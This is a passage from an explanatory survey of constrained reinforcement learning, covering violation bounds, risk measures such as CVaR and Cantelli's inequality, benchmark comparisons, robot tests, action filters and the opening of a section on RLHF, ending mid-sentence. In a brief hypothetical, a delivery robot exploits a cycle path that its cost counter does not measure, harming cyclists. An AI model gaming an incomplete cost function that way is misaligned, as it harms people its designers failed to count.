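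The "zero violation" of the strict version applies only to the policy that the algorithm returns. During training, the agent plans with optimistic cost estimates, so it can exceed the limit in individual episodes. The returned policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all K episodes, so its violation is the average of their signed violations. Zero violation therefore means that cautious episodes offset unsafe ones.

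The episode count also leaves out computation. Each plan mixes the results of many penalty-weight updates, on the order of H⁴/ε⁴ in the version that allows a small excess. In the example, that is 1.6 billion updates, each of which requires solving a complete planning problem.

### Changing rewards, large state spaces and tasks without end

All these counts grow with the number of states, so they are not useful for a robot with a camera, which has too many possible states. In linear models, where rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in known features, the bounds depend on the number of features instead.

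*Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gave the first such result for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. Over K episodes, regret and signed violation are both of order K^(3/4), or about 32,000 for a million episodes. The algorithm occasionally mixes uniform randomness into its policy, which stops the penalty weight from growing too large. But the mixing also enlarges the set of policies the error bars must cover, which makes the estimates less precise.

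Later the same year, Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, replaced the blending with a regulariser that adapts during training. This reduced both totals to order √K, and a second version achieves the same for positive-only violation. The costs may now change arbitrarily as well, and the method works even if ζ is zero.

When costs change, the result depends on the policy used for comparison. Yu, Wei and Lee compare the agent with the best policy that meets the limit in every episode. They cite a 2009 result that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than K if the comparison policy only has to meet the limit on average over all episodes.

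Other tasks, such as controlling a power grid, never restart. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) adds a running tally z of past excess cost to the agent's state. It also adds Φ(z) − Φ(z′) to the reward at each step, where z′ is the new tally. The function Φ is zero when the tally shows a surplus and rises with an excess.

As with the shaping bonus that cannot impose a limit, the terms in the middle cancel. But the last term, −Φ of the final tally, depends on how the agent has behaved, so the agent is penalised for any excess that remains at the end. The reward function never changes, which avoids the complications of a changing penalty weight. Beyond a certain excess, Φ rises linearly, so the reward added at each step stays bounded.

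Over T steps, regret and signed violation are both of order √T, whereas earlier efficient methods for the same broad class of problems reached only T^(2/3). Although the method counts as efficient, a direct implementation takes on the order of S²A·T^(5/2) operations for S states and A actions, which is 10²⁰ for 100 states, 10 actions and a million steps.

### What the assumptions exclude

None of these bounds applies to a policy represented by a general neural network. They require either few enough states to count visits to each one, or features that make the environment exactly linear. The robot's designers would have to find those features before training starts.

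Several methods also require the value of ζ, the margin of the safest policy. This requirement is hard to meet in an unknown environment, because the agent still has to learn which policy is safest. The linear programs of Efroni and colleagues require only that a feasible policy exists, but they take too much computation when there are many states.

Even the results for changing environments assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed. When the costs change, they also assume that the agent learns after each episode what every action would have cost in every state, but a real robot that took the slow route cannot know how many pedestrians it would have passed in the square.

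Most of the theory also assumes that each episode starts fresh, whatever happened in the last one. The average-reward result drops this assumption but requires that the agent can always return to any state that matters in the long run, so it does not cover a robot that can break down permanently or fall into a canal.

Finally, the constants in these bounds can matter more than the growth rates. In a problem with 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps per episode and a 5 per cent chance of failure, OptPess-PrimalDual lowers the limit by more than 1 until well past 10¹⁵ episodes. If ζ = 1, no policy is guaranteed to meet the lowered limit before then, and the bound allows the agent to violate the original limit in every episode up to that point.

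## What does a limit on average cost leave unprotected?

Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 in every episode, while another has no cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the remaining one. Both average 1, so they either both satisfy a limit on average cost or both violate it. The bounds on violation during learning do not distinguish them either, because those bounds also use each policy's expected cost.

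Stricter criteria use the whole distribution of an episode's total cost C. A probability limit, or chance constraint, requires that C exceed a budget b with probability at most p. This is equivalent to a limit on what finance calls value at risk, the smallest budget that C exceeds with probability at most p. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst share of episodes, such as the worst 5 per cent. An every-episode limit requires C ≤ b with probability one. The table applies these criteria to the two policies.

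| Measure | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a cost above 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 |
| Mean cost of the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 100 |
| Highest cost in any episode | 1 | 100 |

With a budget of 1, a probability limit rejects the erratic policy only if p is below 1 per cent. It also doesn't depend on the size of the excess, so an episode with a cost of a million would count the same as one with a cost of 2. CVaR takes the size into account. An every-episode limit is the strictest, because it rules out any policy that could go over budget, however unlikely that is.

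### Why rare events are hard to learn from

The simplest way to train under a probability limit is to give each episode a new cost of 1 if the original cost exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. The average of this new cost is the probability of exceeding the budget, so any method for limiting average cost can also limit this probability.

The difficulty is that the estimate is noisy. If the agent runs the erratic policy for 100 episodes, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them has a high cost, and the policy then looks safe. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* shows that the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the quantity being estimated, is proportional to 1/(qN), where N is the number of episodes and q is the true probability of exceeding the budget. The agent therefore learns less from each batch as the policy becomes safer.

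CVaR has a convenient formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev. For the worst share α of episodes,

CVaR = the minimum over η of η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α

For the erratic policy and α = 0.05, the best η is 0, which gives 1/0.05 = 20. An algorithm can adjust η during training along with the policy and the penalty weight. But only the worst episodes affect the result, so the relative variance is still proportional to 1/(αN).

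### From a probability to a standard deviation

Cantelli's inequality avoids estimating the tail directly. If the total cost has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then for any positive x

P(C ≥ μ + x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²)

Setting x = b − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most p gives

μ + √((1 − p)/p) · σ ≤ b

At p = 0.05 the factor in front of σ is √19, or about 4.36. The steady policy has σ = 0 and meets the condition with a budget of 1. The erratic policy has σ = 9.95 and would need a budget of 44.4, although it exceeds a budget of 1 in only 1 per cent of episodes. The budget is this high because the inequality has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. At p = 0.01 the erratic policy's cost distribution is the worst of these, and the left-hand side is exactly 100.

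Training with this condition requires the expected square of the total cost. A step with cost c adds c² + 2yc to that square, where y is the cost so far. For example, costs of 1 and then 3 add 1 and 9 + 6 = 15, so the square is 16. If the agent's state includes y, these additions can be treated as ordinary step costs, and CPO can use its advantages to predict their total. The resulting algorithm, Canary, replaces CPO's limit on average cost with the Cantelli condition. Like CPO, it has a worst-case bound on the violation after an update.

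The next table shows how much each criterion would restrict the delivery robot, assuming that every fast trip has exactly 4 close passes, the budget is 1, and p and α are both 0.05.

| Requirement | Largest share of fast trips | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | 25% | 7.00 |
| Cost above 1 on at most 5% of deliveries | 5% | 6.20 |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% at most 1 | 1.25% | 6.05 |
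| Cantelli condition | 0.32% | 6.01 |
| Cost at most 1 on every delivery | 0 | 6.00 |

Any policy that meets the Cantelli condition also meets the CVaR limit at the same level, and any policy that meets the CVaR limit meets the probability limit. The robot gives up almost all the benefit of the fast route for this guarantee, although the probability limit alone would allow fifteen times as many fast trips.

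*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* reports a similar trade-off in three simulated tasks with p = 0.02. A four-legged robot had a limited battery, a point robot had to navigate around hazards, and an agent had to cross a small grid with icy squares. Each entry below gives the share of episodes over budget and the reward, averaged over 30 runs and the second half of training.

| Method | Battery | Hazards | Ice |
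|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 81 | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 0.67 |
| CPO with a CVaR limit | 3.8%, 123 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 0.93 |
| PPO with a CVaR limit | 4.8%, 48 | 4.5%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 1.0 |
| CPO with a 0-or-1 cost | 3.0%, 203 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 0.96 |
| PPO without a limit | 69.4%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 1.0 |

Only Canary averaged clearly below 2 per cent in all three tasks. But in the battery task it earned only 6 per cent of the unconstrained reward, less than half as much as the CPO version that missed the limit by one percentage point. In the hazard task, Canary and CPO with a CVaR limit each met the probability limit in 26 of 30 runs, and the CVaR version may have earned more. Much of the lost reward came from Cantelli's inequality itself. In the battery and hazard tasks, no Canary run satisfied the Cantelli condition at the end, yet most still met the probability limit.

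Canary's estimates are stable only when many episodes incur a cost. Their relative variance is proportional to 1/(fN), where f is the share of episodes with any cost. For the erratic policy f is 1 per cent, so a batch may contain no disasters. The estimated mean and standard deviation are then both zero, and the policy again looks safe. The method is therefore better suited to limiting battery use or wear than rare collisions.

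### Limits on the worst outcomes and on single steps

Trust-region methods can handle other criteria by changing the surrogate, the quantity they predict before each update. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) does this for CVaR. It assumes that the total cost follows a normal distribution, so CVaR is also the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. For the worst 5 per cent, that multiple is 2.06, less than half of Cantelli's. The paper derives an upper bound on the CVaR of a new policy, then drops the term that depends on the distance between the old and new policies and relies on the trust region to keep that term small.

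In navigation tests with several simulated robots and a Jackal ground robot, their method met its CVaR limits in every experiment and performed 1.93 times as well as earlier methods. But the normal distribution can be badly wrong about extreme outcomes. It gives a mean of 27.5 for the worst 1 per cent of the erratic policy's episodes, when the true mean is 100. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* found a much larger error in its battery task. A normal distribution with the measured mean and standard deviation implied that about one episode in a billion would exceed the budget, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

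An episode with one dangerous step can also stay within a limit on total cost if the other steps are harmless. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the cost of each step instead. They add the highest cost so far to the state and count only increases in it, which avoids a separate constraint for every step. If the step costs are 2, 1, 5 and 3, the increases are 2, 0, 3 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 5. Because the maximum is now a sum, CPO's theory applies with some changes.

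An earlier version, SCPO, limited only the expected maximum, which again leaves rare extremes unprotected. The newer method requires

expected maximum + k · variance of the maximum ≤ limit

The variance combines the variation between runs from the same starting state with the differences in the average between starting states. If v is the smallest variance that any policy can have, the maximum stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²v + 1). For example, if the smallest standard deviation is 0.1, then v = 0.01 and k = 10 guarantees a probability of only 50 per cent. A 95 per cent guarantee requires a k of about 44. The designer would have to know v in advance to choose k, and if some policy has no variance, v is zero and the formula gives no guarantee.

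Zhao and colleagues settle for a high probability rather than a strict guarantee for every step, which they consider impractical without a model of the environment. A step's cost may have no upper bound, and the agent knows only the costs it has already seen. In their tests on simulated robots, the method had fewer violations than earlier methods and still earned high rewards.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

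Memory can help an agent under the stricter limits, but not when its only limit is on average cost. Suppose the robot makes eight deliveries a day and may have at most 8 close passes on any day. If every fast trip has exactly 4, a robot that keeps count can take the fast route twice a day. It earns 8 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 56, the same as under a limit of 8 on the daily average. A robot that takes the fast route at random on a quarter of its trips also averages 56, but exceeds the limit on 32 per cent of days. A robot that can't remember its earlier trips or tell the time of day can guarantee the limit only by always taking the slow route, which earns 48.

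For this reason, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) allows policies to depend on information about the run so far as well as on the current state. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add one number to the state, the remaining budget, which starts at b and falls with every cost. The agent earns its normal reward until the budget drops below zero, after which a penalty of n replaces the reward at every step. The change affects only the environment, so the designer can use any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

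Sootla and colleagues prove that, with an infinite penalty, any optimal policy that avoids the penalty is also the best policy under the limit on every episode. In practice the penalty, n, must be finite, and they used 200 in one balancing task. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it, which they attribute to numerical problems.

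The double-pendulum balancing task also shows how an average limit can fail in a deterministic environment. CPO and a primal-dual method learned to favour reward from some starting positions and safety from others, so the average stayed within the limit but many individual runs exceeded it. The budget method performed best overall. When the state did not include the remaining budget, the agent left part of the budget unused and earned less reward.

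On simpler pendulum tasks, every test run stayed within budget, sometimes at a lower reward. This is weaker than a guarantee with probability one, because even after 500 runs without a violation, the true violation rate could still be about 0.6 per cent. In Safety Gym, a few runs exceeded the budget. The average reward was also lower than with methods that limit average cost, mainly because the agent put safety ahead of the task in a few runs. The method does not prevent violations during training. However, an agent trained with randomly chosen budgets can later follow a different budget without retraining.

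*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) shows that the form of the penalty determines the kind of limit it enforces. The method tracks the accumulated cost, which gives the same information as the remaining budget.

| Penalty on an episode that exceeds the budget | Limit under which the resulting policy is optimal |
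|---|---|
| A fixed amount | Some limit on the probability of exceeding the budget |
| Proportional to the excess | Some limit on the expected excess |
| Infinite | No episode may exceed the budget |

In the first two rows, the designer sets the size of the penalty and finds out afterwards which limit it corresponds to, as with a fixed penalty on average cost. The best policy also jumps between extremes again. With a budget of 1 per delivery, the robot always takes the fast route when the fixed penalty is below 4 and never takes it when the penalty is above 4, so no fixed penalty makes taking the fast route 5 per cent of the time the single best choice.

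Jiang and colleagues also derive penalty weights large enough to guarantee a chosen probability limit. With a penalty proportional to the whole cost of an episode over budget, their formula gives the robot a weight of 80 for a 5 per cent limit, although a weight just above 1 is enough to keep it off the fast route.

### How hard is it to find the best policy?

Finding the best policy under a limit on average cost is a linear program, but under the other limits it is NP-hard, even if the policy may randomise. The knapsack problem shows why. The task is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. At each step, the agent takes or leaves one item, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. A limit on average weight makes the problem easy because the agent can include a last item with some probability, but randomising does not help under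 an every-episode limit because each selection has to fit.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies policies that must stay within a cost budget at every moment of an episode. It proves that computing even a roughly optimal policy is NP-hard in general, but that the problem becomes tractable if the cost may exceed the budget by a small ε. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient approximation for deterministic policies with a single limit, whether it applies to the average cost, to every episode or to every moment.

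McMahan's later paper, *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, allows several limits of different kinds and gives the first efficient approximation for probability limits. At each step the agent chooses an action and divides its remaining allowance among the states that might come next. Finding the best division is a knapsack problem, so the algorithm considers one possible next state at a time and rounds the allowances to a grid. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy but may exceed each limit by ε. For a probability limit, both the budget and the permitted probability rise by ε.

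"Efficient" here means that the running time grows as a power of the problem's size. With one limit and costs between 0 and 1, the bound on the number of operations is proportional to H⁷S⁶A/ε³ for S states, A actions and H steps. For S = 100, A = 10, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, that expression is about 10²⁵. With a limit on average cost instead, the same problem is a linear program with 20,000 unknowns. If the number of limits grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that nearly meets them all is NP-hard.

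For large problems, the paper suggests using a neural network to divide the allowance. In a knapsack test, this was the fastest of three methods but exceeded the budget most.

### Unmeasured harms and changed conditions

No criterion corrects a faulty cost function, and a stricter criterion can make an unmeasured harm worse. Suppose the robot discovers that taking a cycle path earns a reward of 8. The robot forces cyclists to brake there, but the counter registers only pedestrians, so the recorded cost is zero.

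If the limit is an average of one close pass per delivery, the robot's best policy is to take the fast route on a quarter of deliveries and the cycle path on the rest. If the designer instead allows no more than one close pass on any delivery, the robot can't use the fast route and always takes the cycle path, which protects pedestrians better but harms more cyclists.

The second gap is protection against situations the agent did not encounter in training. Even the guarantee of Sootla and colleagues, which holds with probability one, assumes the transition probabilities and cost function of the training problem. Even if these stay the same, the agent can miss rare events. If a hazard appears in one episode in 10,000 and training lasts 1,000 episodes, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the agent never encounters it. Estimates of CVaR, variance or the maximum cost then omit the hazard.

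Like a running penalty weight, a running count of the budget gives some protection when conditions change. If fast trips now have 8 close passes, the robot with a daily budget of 8 stops after the first trip. But if they have 9, the first trip breaks the limit, because the robot chose it based on how many close passes such trips used to have.

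## Do the methods keep within their limits in tests?

Most tests of soft constraints use a few shared simulators. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Its simulated robots drive to a series of goals, press buttons or push a box, and incur a cost when they enter a hazard zone or hit an obstacle. Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium (2023), adds more robots and tasks, including velocity tasks in which a robot earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. The OmniSafe library implements the algorithms, and its *On-Policy Algorithms* lists PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO, PID control, CPO, PCPO and Sauté RL among those it benchmarks.

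The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode, which allows a running robot to exceed its speed limit on an average of 25 steps in a 1,000-step episode. Researchers train each method several times with different random seeds, which change the chance events in a run, and usually report the average reward and cost at the end of training. A policy that ends within its limit may have exceeded it for most of the training, so some studies also measure the total violation during training.

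In the 2019 study, simple Lagrangian methods kept to the limit better than CPO, the opposite of the result in the original CPO tests. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues note in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the study did not examine the role of the penalty weight.

### Where the final cost ends up

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader comparison on a faster simulator. The team trained ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, and seven safe methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each combination had ten seeds, 500 million training steps per run and a cost limit of 25.

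The tests include three methods not described earlier. P3O raises a penalty coefficient while the cost is over the limit and lowers it otherwise. FOCOPS is a trust-region method, like CPO, but needs only first-order gradients. CRPO takes a step that raises reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step that lowers cost when it is not, without using a penalty weight.

The table covers the 24 combinations of task and level. A method wins a test if it earns the most reward of the methods with an average cost below 25.

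| Method | Tests within the limit | Highest average cost in any test | Tests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 25.3 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 32.5 | 6 |
| PPO with PID control | 19 | 26.5 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 29.0 | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 | 36.3 | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty weight of 1 | 12 | 418.0 | 1 |
| PPO with the remaining budget in the state (Sauté) | 6 | 480.5 | 1 |
| PPO without a limit | 3 | 1,244.7 | 2 |

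The five methods that respond to the measured average cost nearly always ended near or below the limit. The fixed penalty was adequate in half of the tests and far too weak in others. Sauté's penalty was only 1 per step after the budget ran out. In a follow-up on three tasks, raising this penalty to 20 brought the average cost well below 25 but made the reward negative.

The number of tests passed is a crude measure. In the five tests that PID control failed, its average cost was between 25.2 and 26.5, which hardly differs from a pass at 24.9. In three tests even ordinary PPO stayed within the limit, so passing those tests is weak evidence that a method enforces it.

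An agent can also stay within its limit by not doing the task. In the hardest spider task, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. Ordinary PPO earned a reward of 15.6 with a cost of 136, while none of the five responsive methods earned more than 0.1, the reward with which P3O won the test.

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable at meeting the limit but often gave up much of the reward. In the hardest box-pushing task, it earned a reward of 5.8, compared with 40.8 for FOCOPS, at almost the same constraint cost. FOCOPS did well in navigation but barely learned to walk, so neither method is better for every robot.

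On three tasks, every method that Tomilin and colleagues tested earned less reward from camera images than from direct measurements, and the limit was harder to meet. On the other five tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, even without a limit.

### Violations before the end of training

Tomilin and colleagues also measured the average excess over the limit for four of the methods during training on the easiest level. This is a version of positive-only violation.

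P3O won the most tests, but it also had the largest excess on all but one of the tasks where violations occurred. When a humanoid had to run below a speed limit, P3O's final cost was 19.3, comfortably within the cost limit. But its excess averaged more than 25 over the whole of training, so its typical cost was more than double the limit. Episodes lasted at most 2,000 steps, so the run contained at least 250,000 of them, and the excess adds up to more than six million units of cost.

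PID control was designed to reduce violations, and it violated the limit less than the classic update on every task where either method exceeded it. The two had looked similar at the end of training on these easy tasks. All four methods clearly exceeded the limit in two navigation tasks, where the agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

One possible way to avoid this is to teach the task first and add the limit later. Tomilin and colleagues tried this by training an ordinary PPO agent for the first half of the steps, then continuing from the same network with a constrained agent. This helped a walking robot that had learned an overly cautious policy when trained with the constraint from the start. On a robot arm task, however, all the methods except FOCOPS still exceeded the limit at the end.

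### How much depends on the settings?

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that Lagrangian algorithms are sensitive to the starting penalty weight and its step size. The agent may earn little reward if either is too large, and may violate the limit if either is too small.

Spoor and colleagues studied the weight on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten seeds and two limits per task. They trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, selected one weight for each limit, and compared it with the classic update and PID control. The classic update met the limit in 12 of the 16 cases and never missed it by more than 3. PID control and the selected fixed weights each met it in 9.

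The fixed weights did poorly even though the researchers had mapped the trade-off beforehand. In a task where a robot drives in circles, the weight chosen for a cost limit of 25 gave a cost of 4.8. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of the deviations to smoothing in their estimated trade-off curves. Results also varied widely between seeds, so a curve based on averages does not reliably predict a single run.

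The result for PID control is harder to interpret because poor settings could explain why it exceeded its limits. In one navigation task with a limit of 10, the cost averaged 27.5, but Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of small gains and left out the derivative term. Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering the proportional gain from 10 to 1 raised the cost in a similar task from 25.1 to 28.3.

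The average cost can be within the limit even when some runs exceed it. In one velocity task with a limit of 400, the fixed weight gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428 across seeds, a spread so large that some runs must have exceeded 400. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

The choice of limit also affects which method looks best. In the circle task, tightening the limit below about 20 greatly reduces reward, while loosening it above 20 adds little. Testing only at 25 shows just part of this trade-off, so Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at both 20 and 150. Tomilin and colleagues tried limits of 15, 25 and 35 with PPO-Lagrangian. The agent adapted to all three, and tightening the limit reduced reward much more than loosening it increased reward.

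Their tests of other settings, on three tasks with three seeds, were more reassuring about safety. The final cost of PPO-Lagrangian, PID control and FOCOPS stayed close to 25 under most settings. But the reward depended strongly on settings unrelated to safety. PPO has a clipping parameter that determines how much a policy can change in one update. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward in the box-pushing task from 25 to 81.

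FOCOPS, which does not use this parameter, earned 50 in the same tests. That is twice what PPO-Lagrangian earned with the parameter at 0.3, the value in the main comparison, but much less than it earned at 0.1. Much of FOCOPS's lead in that task may therefore come from a PPO setting that suited the task poorly.

This matters for new methods because their inventors usually choose the settings for the competing methods too. SafeMPO did well against highly tuned competitors, so its results are less likely to reflect poor settings for the other methods, but Mattick and colleagues were still testing their own method. In most of the experiments described in earlier sections, researchers were also testing their own methods.

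Results from only a few seeds are also imprecise. Tomilin and colleagues ran 20 seeds on each of the easiest tasks and calculated the margin of error that smaller samples would have given. On average, the 95 per cent confidence interval was about ±90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to be so similar that they gave a narrower interval than all 20. Gao and colleagues tested their excess penalty with three runs per task, and Agnihotri and colleagues tested ACPO with five, so small differences in their results are weak evidence.

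Computing time is one reason for such small samples. The experiments by Spoor and colleagues took about 57,000 hours of processor time. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their evaluation, which took two weeks on a single graphics processor, would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

### How bad are the worst episodes?

Most tests report only an average over episodes. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) also counts the episodes that went over the limit. In its test, a simulated car had to reach a target after one or two million steps of training with PPO-Lagrangian. The cost exceeded the limit in 20.8 per cent of 1,200 test episodes. In most of these (13.2 per cent of all episodes), it was more than four times the limit. Adding signals from a vision–language model made no detectable difference in this task. The study used only three seeds for each length of training.

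OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the costs of individual episodes for four methods on four tasks, with five seeds. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned more reward than P3O and PCPO but had more episodes over the limit. P3O looks better here than in the tests by Tomilin and colleagues, where it went over the limit during training.

However, the plots leave out every value more than three standard deviations from the mean, which could remove the episodes that matter most. The erratic policy described earlier has a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100 and no cost otherwise. Its costly episodes lie almost ten standard deviations from the mean, so a plot made this way would make the policy look perfectly safe.

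Limits of zero are especially hard to meet. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) identify one cause, which they call the safety paradox. Their agent learns a function that estimates which states it can remain safe from. As the policy becomes safer, the agent collects fewer examples of violations, and they prove that the error bound on this estimate grows. A poorer estimate can then make the policy less safe again.

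### Tests on physical robots

Few of these methods have test results from outside simulation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, for example, lists real-world robotics as future work. Kim and Oh's navigation tests with a Jackal ground robot are an exception.

Another exception is a study at Sony by Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six legs that extend like telescopes and end in wheels. It had to stand up from arbitrary starting poses without damaging itself. The researchers gave it no reward at all and described the whole task through five kinds of constraint:

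- At the end, each hip angle and knee position must be within 0.001 radians or metres of its target.
- The robot must not fall over.
- Its body must not touch the floor.
- No hip joint may turn faster than 2 radians per second.
- At the end, the body must be level.

With the reward set to zero, the Lagrangian is a weighted sum of the constraint terms. Training adjusts these penalty weights automatically, so they replace the reward weights that a designer would otherwise tune by hand. In simulation, Ishihara and colleagues compared this approach with five hand-written rewards, using only the final-pose and falling constraints to make the comparison fair. The robot reached the target pose with the constraints but not with any of the hand-written rewards. The researchers acknowledge that a suitable reward may exist, but the test shows that it is not easy to find.

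The weights also show how training progressed. The weight for falling levelled off early, once the robot had learned not to fall. The weights for floor contact and joint speed kept rising. These two constraints allow no violations, so the measured cost can never be below the limit and the classic update can never lower their weights. The constraint on keeping the body level allows a small error, and its weight fell again once the robot could meet it.

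The researchers then ran the trained policy on the physical robot without further training. The robot stood up from all 19 starting poses, including nine difficult ones with extended knees. This is good evidence that the behaviour transfers from simulation, but weaker evidence about safety, because the measurements of contact, joint speed and tilt come from ten simulated runs.

In those runs the highest joint speed averaged 1.7 radians per second, within the limit of 2, whereas without the speed constraint it reached 8.9. The body ended almost perfectly level. There was no sign that the floor-contact constraint helped in the final policy, as contact occurred 0.6 per cent of the time with all five constraints and 0.5 per cent with only the first two.

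The choice of algorithm mattered too. Ishihara and colleagues used their own Lagrangian method, based on an algorithm that learns from stored experience and estimates the whole distribution of future returns. PPO-Lagrangian failed to learn the task. The learning curves average runs with five random seeds, and training took place in simulation, where falls did no damage. The researchers note that constraints alone may not suit a task such as walking as fast as possible, which has no natural threshold.

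### How do action filters compare?

The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues tests hard constraints. In the more demanding of its two tasks, a simulated quadrotor had to hover at a fixed point despite disturbances. The researchers trained five standard algorithms with ten seeds each. Agents without a filter still broke the safety limits after their behaviour had settled, while every agent with a filter stayed safe throughout. Most agents with a filter also learned at least as fast as those without one, partly because they had fewer actions to explore.

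Action replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened less often than projection or masking. In this test, it picked a safe action at random. Projection, which picks the closest safe action, tended to leave the quadrotor at the edge of the safe region, and after a few unsafe proposals in a row, hardly any safe actions remained.

Adding a penalty whenever the filter intervened improved the results further. To see why, suppose a filter blocks the delivery robot's fast route and sends it along the slow one. The robot earns 6 whichever route it proposes, so it has no reason to stop proposing the fast one. With a penalty of 1 for each intervention, proposing the fast route earns 5 and the slow route still earns 6. The robot therefore learns to make safe proposals, and the filter guarantees safety whatever the size of the penalty.

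In the quadrotor task, the filter intervened least on agents trained with this penalty, and they earned more reward than the average unfiltered agent. A constant penalty was enough, though Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning.

The unfiltered agents learned from the task reward alone, so this benchmark does not compare filters with soft constraints. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) makes that comparison on Safety-Gymnasium. Even approximate filters greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training, and the filtered agents performed as well as or better than constrained methods. The filters had to be permissive enough not to block too many safe actions. The researchers who developed the approach again ran the test themselves.

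These results favour filters where a suitable model is available. For the quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues could calculate a set of states from which the aircraft can always remain safe. They report that one step of their implementation takes too much computation for systems with many more dimensions. Filters have also worked on hardware, including a small racing car, but the survey by Krasowski and colleagues lists few real-world applications.

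### Soft training with a filter in use

A designer can also train with a soft constraint and add a filter when the system goes into use. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) do this in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* for robot arms that must follow a planned movement. A classical controller calculates the torque for each joint, and a learned policy adds a correction.

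Safety here means stability. The method learns a Lyapunov function V, a number that is zero when the arm is exactly where it should be and positive otherwise. If V always shrinks fast enough, the arm settles onto its planned path. The requirement is

V̇ + αV ≤ 0

where V̇ is the rate of change of V and α sets how quickly V must shrink. During training, the average violation of this inequality is the cost, and a penalty weight rises while the cost is above its limit. In use, a filter applies the same inequality to every action.

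The filter needs very little computation because V̇ depends linearly on the torque τ. The inequality can therefore be written as b·τ ≤ c, where b and c depend on the current state, and the closest torque that satisfies it is

τ − b · max(0, b·τ − c) / ‖b‖²

For a single joint with b = 2 and c = 4, a proposed torque of 3 gives 6, which is above the limit of 4. The filter lowers the torque to 2, which gives the limit. A proposed torque of 1 would pass unchanged.

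The soft constraint makes the policy favour actions that the filter will accept, and the filter catches violations that a limit on the average would permit. But the filter depends on a learned Lyapunov function and a learned model of the arm's motion, so errors in the model weaken its guarantee. In some states b is zero, so the torque has no immediate effect on V. The filter then cannot enforce the inequality, which holds only if V would shrink fast enough anyway.

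Cirrincione and Fagiolini report that tracking error on a two-joint arm fell by 41 per cent under normal friction and by 24 per cent under stronger friction, mostly because of the learned Lyapunov function. These figures measure how accurately the arm follows its path, not how often it violates a safety limit. Training also converged for a model of a seven-joint industrial arm, the Franka Emika Panda. On that model, they found a problem with initialising the learned function from an existing one, as designers would normally do to save time.

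## How are soft constraints used to train language models?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt x is the state, the complete response y is the action, and the model is the policy π(y | x). Most methods treat each response as an episode with a single decision, like one of the delivery robot's trips.

Developers commonly train such policies with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They start with a reference model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating examples. People compare pairs of its responses, and a separate network, the reward model, learns scores r(x, y) that predict their choices. The standard formula gives the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ as

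1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

A lead of one point therefore means a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison. In the last stage, reinforcement learning maximises

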